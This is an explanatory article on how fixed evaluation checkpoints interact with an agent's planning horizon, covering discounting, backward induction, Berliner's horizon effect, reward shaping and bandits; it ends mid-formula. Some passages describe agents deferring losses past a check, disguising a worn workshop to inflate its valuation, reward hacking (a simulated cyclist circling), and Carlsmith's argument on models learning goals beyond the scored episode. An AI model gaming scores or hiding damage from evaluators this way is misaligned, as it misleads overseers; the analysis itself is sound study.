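# Fixed evaluation checkpoints and an agent's planning horizon

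## When the score is taken and how far ahead the agent plans

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal through a series of actions, observing the result of each before choosing the next. It might write software, steer a drone or run a simulated shop. People who train or test an agent have to decide when to score its work. They usually choose this moment, called a checkpoint, in advance. It might be the end of a training run, a time limit or the last day of a simulation. (Engineers also call a saved copy of a model a checkpoint.) An agent's actions have effects before and after the checkpoint, but the score counts only some of them. The timing of the checkpoint can therefore favour one kind of plan over another, whether or not anyone intended it.

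### Rewards, returns and two horizons

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from feedback on its own actions without being told the correct ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes the basic loop, in which the agent repeatedly observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that rates the immediate result. An episode is one run of the task, from start to cut-off, and the return is the sum of its rewards. The agent aims for a high return, which can mean passing up the next reward. Bista gives the example of a drone that serves as a flying base station for wireless users. Hovering over a dense crowd earns a high reward at once, but the battery is low. Flying off to recharge earns less now but may save the mission.

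Later rewards often count for less. The usual device is a discount factor, written γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for every further step of delay:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here G is the return and R₁, R₂ and so on are the successive rewards. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts. With γ close to 1, distant rewards get nearly full weight. A common way to express γ as a number of steps is the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) also uses. A γ of 0.5 gives two steps, and 0.875 gives eight. The weights decline gradually, so at γ = 0.875 a reward that comes eight steps later still keeps about a third of its weight. By contrast, a loss the day after a checkpoint has no weight at all.

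The evaluation horizon is the period whose results can affect the score. The planning horizon is how far ahead the agent considers consequences when it chooses. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) treats the evaluation horizon as part of the problem, which the planner cannot change, and the planning horizon as a setting of the planner that "need not match" it. The "time horizon" introduced at the evaluation organisation METR in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) measures the length of the tasks a model can finish, counted in human working time, rather than how far ahead the model plans.

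Some episodes have no fixed length. A game of chess, for example, ends when somebody wins or the players draw. The survey *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) calls a problem indefinite-horizon if the agent works until it reaches a goal and the number of steps isn't known in advance. In a finite-horizon problem, the evaluator counts a fixed number of stages. Chen, Ross and Youssef (2024) note in passing in *Finite-Sample Analysis of the Monte Carlo Exploring Starts Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* that when all episodes share one fixed length, the best action generally depends on the time as well as the state. For example, a shopkeeper with the same cash and stock should order differently in the first week than just before closing down.

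### Three plans over six months

For example, the manager of a small business might have to commit to one of three plans for six months. Steady earns 2 a month. Invest loses 2 a month for three months, while the manager builds something, and then earns 10 a month. Harvest earns 5 a month for three months, by wearing out equipment and using up goodwill, and then loses 6 a month. The table shows the balance at the end of each month.

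| Plan | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 | Month 6 | Average balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 7 |
| Invest | −2 | −4 | −6 | 4 | 14 | 24 | 5 |
| Harvest | 5 | 10 | 15 | 9 | 3 | −3 | 6.5 |

The same three plans rank differently depending on when and how the owner scores them. At month 3, Harvest has the highest balance at 15, followed by Steady at 6 and Invest at −6. At month 6 the order is reversed, with Invest at 24, Steady at 12 and Harvest at −3. If the owner averages the six monthly balances, Steady ranks first at 7, followed by Harvest at 6.5 and Invest at 5.

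The balances at month 3 and month 6 are endpoint scores, since each reads the state at one final moment. The average is a path score, which combines several or all moments of a run. Path scores have biases too. If the half-year starts in January, January's earnings count in all six monthly balances and June's in only one, so the average gives the first month six times the weight of the last. This discount on later earnings explains why Invest comes last on the average despite having by far the highest final balance.

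An endpoint score can also reflect the past. A balance accumulates, so at month 6 it equals the undiscounted return over the whole half-year, including early losses. A finished computer program, by contrast, shows little of how it was written. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to recover some of that history. They ran seven language models on 36 long research and engineering tasks, three times each, and computed further scores from the checkpoints along each run. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had similar final scores, 0.663 and 0.652 on a scale from 0 to 1. But GPT-5.5 was better at turning its ideas into working results (0.958 against 0.889), and Gemini was better at holding on to gains and recovering from setbacks (0.920 against 0.858). On another path score, which rewards reaching a good result early, both models got 0.555. Whether scoring the path reveals a difference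 that the endpoint hides therefore depends on what the evaluator computes from the path.

A manager in the business example might choose Harvest without thinking about month 4. This is myopia, which means choosing as if consequences beyond a short horizon did not count. Another manager might foresee the losses but choose Harvest anyway because the owner checks the books at month 3. This is deferral, which means moving costs, or the payoff of a plan, to after a checkpoint. (Invest also defers when the check is at month 3, because its payoff arrives later.) The two Harvest managers produce identical books. One way to tell them apart is to announce that the check will move to month 6. The deferring manager then switches to Invest, while the myopic one stays with Harvest.

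Month 6 is itself an arbitrary stopping point. Invest is then earning 10 a month and Harvest is losing 6, but the balance doesn't reflect either rate unless the owner adds a terminal value, an estimate of what the business is worth from that point on.

### What a checkpoint is for

Checkpoints are used to shape a model during training and to rank or certify a finished model, and they also serve as deadlines that the agent knows about. People often discuss these three roles together, though evidence about one may be only weak evidence about the others.

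In training, developers use the score to adjust the model's internal numbers so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. If the training episodes stop at month 3, conduct like Harvest's receives the most reward, and the losses of month 4 don't affect the adjustment. This can happen even if the agent doesn't know that a checkpoint exists and has never reasoned about dates.

Testing a finished model affects which model people buy, release or call the best, but doesn't change the model itself. The ranking can depend on when the score is taken. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave models engineering tasks lasting hours and graded only the last version each model submitted. The top-ranked model depended on the time limit. Rankings can also influence which models get built. A laboratory that keeps whichever candidate does best at month 3 will tend to keep the Harvest-like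 one, even if no training episode ended at month 3.

A deadline affects an agent's behavior through the information the agent has about it. Anthropic's *Task budgets* page describes a setting that gives Claude models an allowance of tokens, the word fragments a language model reads and writes. The model receives a running countdown and uses it to set priorities and finish in an orderly way. An agent's stated limit, the one it is told about, can matter even if the agent never reaches it. When Cole and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5 that it had eight hours instead of four, it scored higher on both tasks they tried, although none of its runs reached the limit.

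One date can serve several of these purposes. A benchmark that states its time limit in the instructions ranks the models and also gives them a deadline. If a developer trains on similar tasks, the same limit also shapes the next model. This makes results harder to interpret. An agent that drops a slow but promising approach when time is running out may have planned well for the time it had. An evaluator would need to see it make the same choice with time to spare before calling it myopic.

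### When the agent looks less far than the score reaches

Myopia can come from inside the agent, however late the check. Suppose the owner will read the balance at month 6, but the manager discounts each month's delay by γ. Every plan brings a constant amount in months 1 to 3 and another constant amount in months 4 to 6, so the three discounted returns share the factor 1 + γ + γ². What remains to compare is:

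- Harvest: 5 − 6γ³
- Steady: 2 + 2γ³
- Invest: 10γ³ − 2

The manager chooses Harvest when γ is below about 0.72, Steady when it is between about 0.72 and 0.79, and Invest when it is higher. These thresholds correspond to effective horizons of about three and a half months and nearly five months. With a horizon shorter than about three and a half months, the manager makes the same choice as if the check fell at month 3.

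A longer planning horizon can lead an agent to a plan with a worse total. Samiei and colleagues give a small example. At a fork, the left branch gives a reward of 10 at once, and the right branch gives 0, then 50, then −50. With discount factor γ, the right branch is worth 50γ − 50γ². At γ = 0.1 that is 4.5, and the agent goes left. At γ = 0.5 it is 12.5, and the agent goes right. At γ = 0.9 it is 4.5 again, and the agent goes left. Without discounting, the right branch is worth 0, so the agent with γ = 0.5 gets a lower total than the one with γ = 0.1. It gives enough weight to the 50 to go right, but too little to the loss that follows. In their other fork, a reward of 200 lies several steps beyond an immediate 10, and a longer horizon only helps. The 200 is worth 5.12 at γ = 0.4, 12.5 at γ = 0.5, and more as γ increases further.

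How far ahead an agent should plan also depends on the task. The same researchers trained simple agents to collect 40 items scattered over a grid within 5,000 steps. The best results came from effective horizons of only 16 to 32 steps. When a large prize had a time limit and lay apart from several small ones, the best horizon was 128 steps. These are small grid worlds with a handful of runs per setting, so the figures will not carry over to language models. But they show that a planning horizon can be a tiny fraction of the evaluation horizon without lowering the agent's score, as long as good short-range choices add up to a good total.

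Jiang and colleagues found that a shorter planning horizon can also help when the planner has to estimate how its world works from limited data, which makes its forecasts unreliable. They proved that the number of policies (rules for choosing actions) that could turn out to be optimal grows with the planner's γ, from one at γ = 0, barring ties, to almost all of them as γ approaches 1. A planner with a long horizon therefore has more chances to pick a policy that suits only the accidents of its data. Their bound on the resulting loss has two parts. One shrinks as the planner's γ approaches the γ of the evaluation, because the planner is then pursuing what the evaluator measures. The other grows with the planner's γ and falls as data accumulates. The best γ balances the two. In tests on 1,000 randomly generated problems with ten states and two actions each, all evaluated at γ = 0.99, the best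 planning γ could lie below 0.99, and it tended to rise as the planner got more data.

Ignoring months 4 to 6 is therefore a mistake for the manager if the forecasts for those months are sound. If they are little better than guesses, giving them less weight may be the wiser policy, even with the owner's check at month 6, so a short planning horizon does not prove a defect.

### When the agent looks further than the score reaches

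An agent may also plan beyond the point when its score is taken. In *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) imagines training a model to collect as many gold coins as possible within ten minutes. He calls this period the incentivized episode, the span of time whose results training directly pressures a model to care about. Training rewards nothing that happens in the eleventh minute, but the model could still learn the goal "maximize gold coins over all time", because that goal may lead to equally good behaviour during the ten minutes. Carlsmith compares this with evolution, which has had only a few billion years to act but has produced some people who care about what happens in a trillion years. The argument shows that such a goal is possible but doesn't include an estimate of how often training would produce one.

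Scores alone may not reveal an agent of this kind. If the check is at month 6, a manager who cares about the next ten years and one who cares only about the balance in June both pick Invest. If the check is at month 3, the long-sighted manager has a harder choice. Invest is better for the business but has the worst balance of the three options at the check. Harvest secures a good review, and perhaps the manager's job, but it harms the business.

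## What a cut-off does to the best plan

If a manager wants only the highest score, the standard way to find the plan that earns it is to start at the last step and work backwards.

### Solving the problem backwards

Backward induction finds the best action for the last step, uses that result to find the best action for the step before it, and continues to the start. The rule behind it is the Bellman equation. For a task of H steps, numbered from 0, Kalyanakrishnan, Shah and Guguloth (2025), in *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL as an Application*, give a version that amounts to this:

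V(s, t) = max over a of [R(s, a, t) + γ · E V(s′, t + 1)], with V(s, H) = 0

V(s, t) is the most total reward that an agent in state s can expect from step t onwards. R(s, a, t) is the immediate reward for action a, and E V(s′, t + 1) is the average value of the states the action may lead to. The condition V(s, H) = 0 is the cut-off, which makes every state worth nothing at step H, whatever the agent has built or destroyed by then.

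For example, a manager runs a workshop that is either in good condition or worn. If it is good, the manager can maintain it, which earns 3 this month and keeps it good, or run it down, which earns 5 and leaves it worn. If it is worn, the manager can carry on, which earns 1 and leaves it worn, or repair it, which costs 4 and makes it good. Future earnings are not discounted. With one month left, only the immediate sum matters, so the manager runs down a good workshop for 5 or carries on in a worn one for 1. With two months left, maintaining a good workshop earns 3 now and 5 in the final month, for a total of 8, while running it down earns 5 and then 1, for a total of 6. The table continues the calculation, always assuming the best choices in the months that follow.

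| Months left | Good: maintain | Good: run down | Worn: carry on | Worn: repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 1 | −4 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 11 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 14 | 9 | 5 | 7 |

With three or more months left, the manager should maintain a good workshop and repair a worn one. With two months left, a repair would no longer earn back its cost. In the last month, the manager should run down even a good workshop. This plan is sound if the workshop really closes at the end of that month, but wasteful if somebody else takes over. A good workshop is worth 7 more than a worn one to anyone who will run it for at least three months, and the manager has destroyed that difference to gain 2.

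The case for running down the workshop depends on knowing when it will close. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* notes that a discount factor γ can also represent a process that ends with probability 1 − γ at each step, such as a robot that may break down. Suppose the workshop has a 10% chance of closing after each month. Its prospects are the same however long it has survived, so the best rule is always to maintain and repair. The manager should give up repairs only if the monthly chance of closure exceeds about 29%, and should run down a good workshop only if that chance exceeds 50%.

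### How much a cut-off can miss

Discounting also limits how much can lie beyond a cut-off. If every reward is between 0 and r_max, the rewards after the first H steps add up to at most

γ^H · r_max + γ^(H+1) · r_max + … = γ^H · r_max / (1 − γ)

The table sets r_max to 1.

| γ | Effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ) | Highest possible return | Most that can come after 10 steps | Most that can come after 100 steps | Steps until less than 1% can remain |
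|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 3.5 | 0.0003 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 90.4 | 36.6 | 459 |

A cut-off at the effective horizon can therefore miss more than a third of the possible return. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, prefers to define the effective horizon as the point by which half of the total weight has passed, which is about 7 steps for γ = 0.9 and 69 for γ = 0.99. The bound that Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues use implies that a cut-off after ln(V/e)/(1 − γ) steps keeps the error within a chosen e, where V is the highest possible return.

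The bound applies to the choice of plan as well as to its score. If the cut-off can miss at most e of a plan's value, the plan that scores best up to the cut-off is at most e worse than the best plan overall, or at most 2e worse if rewards can be as low as −r_max. These bounds require discounting. If an owner cares as much about next year as about this month, γ = 1 and there is no limit to what the cut-off can miss. For example, a business that loses 6 a month from month 4 onwards can lose any amount if it runs long enough.

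### Deadlines that move

Marcus Hutter faced the cut-off problem when he designed AIXI, an idealized mathematical model of an agent. AIXI considers every computable world that fits its observations, gives simpler worlds more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, he calls the choice of horizon the "only significant arbitrariness" in the model. A fixed lifetime gives the right plan if the lifetime is known, but it usually isn't, because how long people run a system depends on how good its output is. Discounting by a factor γ only replaces the lifetime with another arbitrary time scale, 1/(1 − γ). The horizon could also grow with the agent's age, and Hutter remarks that people of age k seldom plan for more than about the next k years.

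An agent with no horizon can end up putting off its reward forever. In Hutter's example, an agent can take s² days of holiday after s consecutive days of work, and earns a reward only on holiday. If it lives for 110 days, its best plan is to work for 10 and rest for 100. Repeatedly working for 2 days and resting for 4 would give it holidays on only two thirds of its days. The longer the agent lives, the later its best plan starts the holiday. If it lives forever, it never stops working and its total reward is zero.

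A very short horizon can produce the same result if it moves forward with the agent. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) describes a prize that the agent can take only once and that grows while unclaimed. It is worth 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3 and so on. An agent with a two-step horizon compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step, and waits. At step 2 it compares 2/3 with 3/4, and waits again. Because it plans at every step to take the prize at the next one, it never takes it.

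A wider window doesn't help. An agent that looks a thousand steps ahead always finds that the best time to collect is the last step it can see, and that step keeps moving forward, so it never collects. Even a horizon that grows with the square of the agent's age can lead to very poor results, according to *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*. A fixed deadline at step 10 makes the agent collect its prize at that step, for 10/11, although the same kind of deadline makes the manager run down the workshop. An agent with γ = 0.9 takes the prize at step 3, and one with γ = 0.99 takes it at step 9 or 10, which it values equally.

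Lattimore and Hutter proved exactly which ways of weighting the future avoid such changes of plan. At every later step, the agent's weights for the remaining dates must be a rescaled copy of its original weights for those dates. A fixed deadline meets this condition, because the remaining dates up to the deadline keep their weight of 1 and everything after it keeps its weight of 0. A moving window doesn't, because each step gives full weight to a date that had none before. If the weights depend only on the length of the delay, only the usual discounting, with a constant γ, meets the condition.

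The agent fails partly because it wrongly predicts its own later actions. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) calls this failure an artifact of bad planning. At every step, the two-step agent expects to take the prize at the next step, but it never does. Lattimore and Hutter show that an agent that knows its weights will shift can still find a rational policy by treating its later selves as other players in a game. Such an agent may even benefit from restricting its later choices in advance.

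People show a similar pattern. Many would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. Economists often model this with hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight of a reward falls steeply at first and then more slowly as the delay grows. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) gave simulated agents this kind of discounting, and they procrastinated.

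Moving windows are nevertheless common. A chess program that searches a fixed number of moves ahead has one, for example. Lattimore and Hutter observe that serious inconsistency seems rare in such programs, presumably because few games contain anything like the growing prize. Chess programs did have a different problem at the edge of the window.

### The horizon effect

Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and former world correspondence chess champion, named this fault the horizon effect in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973). Chess programs of the time searched a set number of plies ahead (a ply is one move by one side). At the end of each line of play, a formula rated the position by counting pieces and a few other features. The program then chose the move that led to the best rating. Anything the formula couldn't detect at that point did not affect the choice.

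Berliner's *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974) describes a position in which White is bound to lose a bishop. The program searches three plies deep. If White retreats the bishop, Black advances a pawn to trap it, White makes some other move, and the program rates the bishop as lost. The program then finds a line it rates higher, which starts with a pawn move that attacks a black knight. Black takes the pawn and White retreats the bishop. Black's trapping move now falls at ply four, beyond the search, so the program rates the bishop as safe and only the pawn as lost.

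One turn later the bishop is in as much danger as before, and the program looks for something else to sacrifice. It might give up a rook for a bishop. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row and go from well ahead to hopelessly behind. These moves look like deferral, since the program gives up material to push a loss past the point where it stops counting. But the program is only comparing ratings, some of which omit the loss, and has no plan to hide it.

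He also describes the opposite case, which he calls the positive horizon effect, where the program takes a smaller gain early because a larger one lies beyond its horizon. In his example, White has a pawn close to promotion. A slow bishop manoeuvre would force it through and win a queen, but this takes more than three plies. The program instead pushes the pawn at once to gain some material, which leaves it with a much harder win.

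A natural response is to search further, and some programs of the period extended their preferred line by two plies before choosing it. This exposes a threat that takes one move to carry out, but can still miss one that takes two. Berliner concluded that moving the horizon could not solve the problem. He chose his positions to show the mechanism in weak early programs, so they don't tell us how often it occurs. They do show that it requires no foresight by the program, only a fixed search depth and a rating that misses something.

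### Putting a value on what is left

The rating at the end of a chess search is a terminal value. It replaces V(s, H) = 0 in the Bellman equation with an estimate of what the final state is worth. If the estimate is exactly right for every state, the cut-off doesn't change the best plan, because the backward calculation starts from the same numbers it would have reached by starting at a later date. In the workshop example, the owner could credit the manager with 7 for handing over a good workshop. In the last month, maintaining is then worth 3 + 7 = 10, against 5 for running it down, and repairing a worn workshop is worth −4 + 7 = 3, against 1 for carrying on. The manager therefore maintains a good workshop and repairs a worn one in the last month, as in every other month.

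The credit doesn't have to be exact. Anything above 2 stops the run-down, and anything above 5 also makes a last-month repair worthwhile. But the estimation method matters a great deal, as the three business plans show. The next table adds two terminal values to the balance at month 3. One is the correct result for months 4 to 6, and the other assumes that the next three months will be like the last three.

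| Plan | Balance at month 3 | Correct later value | Total | Extrapolated later value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 6 | +6 | 12 | +6 | 12 |
| Invest | −6 | +30 | 24 | −6 | −12 |
| Harvest | 15 | −18 | −3 | +15 | 30 |

The correct values restore the month-6 ranking, with Invest first. Extrapolation keeps the month-3 ranking and widens the gaps, so that Harvest leads Invest by 42 instead of 21. It therefore doesn't correct for the early cut-off. Moderate errors do less harm, because Invest leads Steady by 12 in the correct totals and stays first as long as every estimate is off by less than 6.

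Somebody has to supply the estimate, and the people who know most may also have the strongest reason to distort it. The manager knows how worn the equipment is but gains from a high figure. An outside valuer has less to gain but doesn't know the equipment as well. In the early chess programs, the programmer wrote the formula in advance and could not foresee every position in which it would be wrong.

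The agent can also influence the estimate by changing what the valuer sees. Suppose a coat of paint costs 1 and makes a worn workshop pass for a good one. In the last month, running the workshop down and painting it brings 5 − 1 + 7 = 11, compared with 10 for honest maintenance. Any disguise that costs less than 2 has this effect. The owner pays a bonus of 7 for value that isn't there, and may make plans that assume the workshop is in good repair. Berliner's programs did something comparable, without any concept of disguise, by timing their moves so that the formula overrated the position at the search limit. An agent that picks the best-rated of many outcomes will tend to pick one that is rated too highly.

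Berliner suggests remedies besides a deeper search. One is to apply the same rules at the end of a line as in the search itself, so that a threat can't disappear just because the line has ended. Another is to keep a description of each bad consequence the search finds and check at the end whether it is really gone. A business owner could similarly list the problems that came up before month 3 and check whether the manager solved each one or put it off.

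If the only problem is that results arrive late, the evaluator can wait for them instead of estimating them. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that learn of their rewards after a delay. It extends the counting period from H steps to 2H, but includes only rewards that the agent earned in the first H. A business doing the same would wait for customers to pay their March invoices before closing its March books. Those books would still leave out the damage that March's decisions do in April.

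### When a shorter view does better

A terminal value is a forecast, and so is every later step of a long plan. If the forecasts are poor, planning fewer steps ahead can work better. Jiang and colleagues found this for planners with little data, and also in a case where the model was accurate. In that case they used UCT, a search method that judges actions by simulating many possible futures, on RockSample, a standard test problem in which a rover looks for valuable rocks. Episodes usually lasted hundreds of steps, but the rover did best when its simulations went to an intermediate depth, within a tested range of up to about 20 steps. With few simulations, the estimates for distant steps were mostly noise, so the best depth increased as the researchers raised the number of simulations from 5,000 to 20,000 and then 100,000.

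The same researchers tried a practical way to choose the horizon. They held out part of the data, planned on the rest with several values of γ, and kept the value whose plan did best on the held-out part. Across 10,000 random problems, no fixed γ was best for every amount of data, but this procedure came close to the best one for each amount. However, a small set of held-out data can make a short-sighted plan look better than it is.

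Poor observation can have a similar effect to poor forecasts. In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2025) generated 10,000 random problems with ten states each, and merged states so that the agent could distinguish only eight, six, four, two or one. For each version, they found the γ above which planning further ahead no longer changed the best policy. This threshold tended to fall as the agent could distinguish fewer states. When all ten states looked the same, γ = 0 was enough, since an agent that can't tell which state it is in gains little from planning to reach another.

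They also trained agents on Cartpole, a simulated task in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. They trained ten agents for each combination of five γ values and three levels of sensor noise. With clean sensors, the longest horizon (γ = 0.98) gave the best results. With mild noise, some shorter horizons did better. With heavy noise, no agent learned the task at any γ. Cartpole is one small control problem, and the mathematical results cover only problems with a finite number of states.

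In all of these experiments, the agent planned over a shorter horizon but was still scored on its long-run performance. The results support letting an agent plan over a short horizon when its information is poor, but not evaluating it early.

A planner with perfect information can sometimes look only a short way ahead and still lose little. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari (2016) identified features of a problem that limit this loss. Lefebvre and Durand build on two of them: how much the agent's actions affect which state comes next, and how much the states differ in value. If either is close to zero, a short-sighted agent loses little. For example, a system that recommends products can treat each recommendation separately if today's choice has no effect on tomorrow's results. In the workshop, by contrast, the manager's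 choice alone decides next month's condition, and a good workshop is worth up to 7 more than a worn one, so a manager who looks only one month ahead runs it down at once and never repairs it.

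## Scoring the end, scoring the path, and choosing when to check

An owner who has settled the dates of the checks still has to turn the results into a score. Let x₀ be the balance at the start and x₁, x₂, …, x_T the balances at T checks. Four simple rules are:

- Final state: x_T
- Sum of progress: (x₁ − x₀) + (x₂ − x₁) + … + (x_T − x_(T−1))
- Average level: (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_T) / T
- Best result so far: the largest of x₁, x₂, …, x_T

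With six monthly checks and a starting balance of 0, the three business plans score as follows.

| Rule | Steady | Invest | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final state | 12 | 24 | −3 |
| Sum of progress | 12 | 24 | −3 |
| Average level | 7 | 5 | 6.5 |
| Best result so far | 12 | 24 | 15 |

Steady wins only on the average. Harvest ends with a loss but still beats Steady on the best result so far, because its balance reached 15 in month 3.

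### Paying for progress

The final state and the sum of progress always give the same ranking. Each balance between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so the sum telescopes, leaving only x_T − x₀. Even if the owner checked the books every day and paid the manager for each change, the total would depend only on the first and last balances. Extra checks therefore need not change the incentive of a manager who cares about the total.

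The cancellation works only if the owner charges for losses at the same rate as they pay for gains. If the owner pays for good months and ignores bad ones, Harvest earns 15 instead of −3 and overtakes Steady. A manager who can quit after month 3 and keep the bonuses gets the same 15. A benchmark that gives partial credit for milestones has the same flaw if an agent keeps the credit after breaking what it built.

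In the lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) gives a simple case. A bicycle loses 1 point for every step and gains 100 at the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each step in the right direction. A step forward now gains 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the bicycle gains 1 point each time it goes forward and back, and can score higher by never arriving. This happened in a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm. They rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

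Discounting also breaks the cancellation. If the manager discounts at γ = 0.5 a month, the monthly changes are worth 7.4 under Harvest, 3.9 under Steady and −1.3 under Invest, so the manager picks Harvest even though the undiscounted payments add up to the final balance. The owner can correct this by paying γ times the new balance minus the old balance. The discounted payments then telescope to γ⁶x₆, which is 0.38 for Invest, 0.19 for Steady and −0.05 for Harvest. This formula deducts a share 1 − γ of the new balance from the plain progress payment every month, and the deductions on early gains exactly offset the manager's impatience. However, the owner has to know the manager's γ, and the differences between the plans are small because a payment that depends on month 6 is worth very little to such an impatient manager.

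### Hints that leave the goal alone

The same formula lets a designer give a learning agent hints on top of its normal reward. The designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), a number for how promising it looks. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that this potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever potentials the designer picks. They also showed that, without further assumptions about the task, no other kind of added reward offers this guarantee. Their proof uses the Bellman equation to show that shaping lowers the long-run value of every action available in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the actions keep the same order. In the bicycle example, potentials that rise by 3 with each step forward would add 3 for going forward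 and subtract 3 for going back, so the agent would gain nothing by riding back and forth.

Shaping can still change what a short-sighted agent does. If Φ(s) is the true long-run value of each state, the agent can find the best action by comparing immediate shaped rewards. In the workshop example, a good workshop is worth 7 more than a worn one, so the owner can set Φ to 7 for good and 0 for worn. With no discounting, running down a good workshop brings 5 − 7 = −2, against 3 for maintaining it. Repairing a worn one brings −4 + 7 = 3, against 1 for carrying on. A manager who looks only one month ahead now maintains a good workshop and repairs a worn one. Monthly payments for changes in cash wouldn't change the manager's choices this way, because cash doesn't reflect the state of the equipment.

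Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, a learner that starts with the shaping potentials added to its estimates makes the same updates as one that receives the extra shaping rewards. Shaping therefore affects how the agent learns but not which policy is best.

Episodes of finite length need one more condition. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, added up the extra rewards over an episode of N steps:

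shaped return = original return + γ^N · Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The starting potential Φ(s₀) is the same for every plan, but the final potential Φ(s_N) depends on where the agent ends up. In Grześ's example, an agent can finish in one of two states. One gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, and the other gives no reward but has a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the last step yields 100 + 10γ in the first case and 1,000γ in the second, so the agent prefers the state with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

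Grześ sets the potential to zero in whatever state a run ends, including a run that stops at a time limit. The last step then takes back all the extra reward the agent has gained from the potential. The same state can keep its normal potential in runs that continue past it. With several agents, a nonzero final potential can also create a new equilibrium, a set of strategies where no agent gains by changing only its own. In a two-player game with possible outcomes of +10, −10 and +9, a large enough potential on the −10 outcome leads both players to it.

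The leftover term, γ^N · Φ(s_N), is a terminal value. A designer who only wants to give hints has to remove it, but an owner who wants the workshop to be in good condition at the end should keep it. If the owner sets the final potential to zero, the manager compares 5 − 7 with 3 − 7 in the last month and runs the workshop down again.

### Averages and best results

Rewarding the level at each check creates a different incentive from rewarding improvement. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares the two for a robot learning to move. Direct shaping gives the robot the current value of Φ at every step, while potential-based shaping gives it the improvement in Φ. Direct shaping therefore rewards the robot repeatedly for an early gain that it keeps.

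The average balance does the same for the manager. Earnings in month t count in 7 − t of the six balances, so their weight is (7 − t)/6. Together, months 1 to 3 have a weight of 2.5, and months 4 to 6 have a weight of 1. The averages follow directly:

- Steady: 2.5 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 7
- Invest: 2.5 × (−2) + 1 × 10 = 5
- Harvest: 2.5 × 5 + 1 × (−6) = 6.5

Invest would have to earn 12 a month in the second half to match Steady's average balance, but only 6 a month to match its final balance.

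Averaging monthly earnings would remove this bias, because each month would then count once. Invest would lead with 4 a month, followed by Steady with 2 and Harvest with −0.5. Averaging levels makes more sense if the owner benefits from the level at every moment. For example, people drink from a reservoir every day, so clean water is worth as much in spring as in autumn, and improving it earlier brings more benefit.

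If an agent is scored on its best result so far, later losses don't lower its score. Suppose the manager has a balance of 15 and can either gain 1 for sure or take a gamble with equal chances of gaining 5 and losing 20. The gamble lowers the expected final balance from 16 to 7.5 but raises the expected best result from 16 to 17.5, because a loss leaves the best result at 15. This is harmless if the agent can go back to its best result, as a programmer can return to a saved version of the code, but a business can't return to its balance of three months ago.

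### Learning along the way

An agent that only has to deliver one good answer can try things that probably won't work, but those trials tend to lower its score if every step counts. Researchers study this trade-off with multi-armed bandits, named after slot machines. The agent has several options, called arms, each with a fixed average reward that it doesn't know. On every turn, it pulls one arm and sees the reward.

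*Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) compares a path score with an endpoint score. The path score, cumulative regret, is the difference between the average payoff of the best arm and that of the arm the agent pulled, summed over every turn. The endpoint score, simple regret, is the same difference for the one arm the agent recommends after n turns.

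For example, three arms might succeed 60%, 50% and 30% of the time. An agent that pulls each of them 30 times has a cumulative regret of 30 × 0.1 + 30 × 0.3 = 12. If it then recommends the 60% arm, its simple regret is zero.

The appropriate score depends on who is harmed by poor choices during the trials. When doctors test treatments for a severe disease, every patient who gets a worse treatment suffers, so cumulative regret matters. A company that tests several formulas for a skin cream cares mainly about the one it will sell, so simple regret is the better measure.

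Bubeck and colleagues proved that an agent can't do extremely well on both. Suppose a strategy keeps expected cumulative regret within a constant multiple of some function ε(n), whatever the success rates of the arms. Take any three or more arms that either succeed or fail, with different success rates, none of them 100%. For at least one ordering of these arms,

expected simple regret ≥ (Δ/2) · e^(−D·ε(n))

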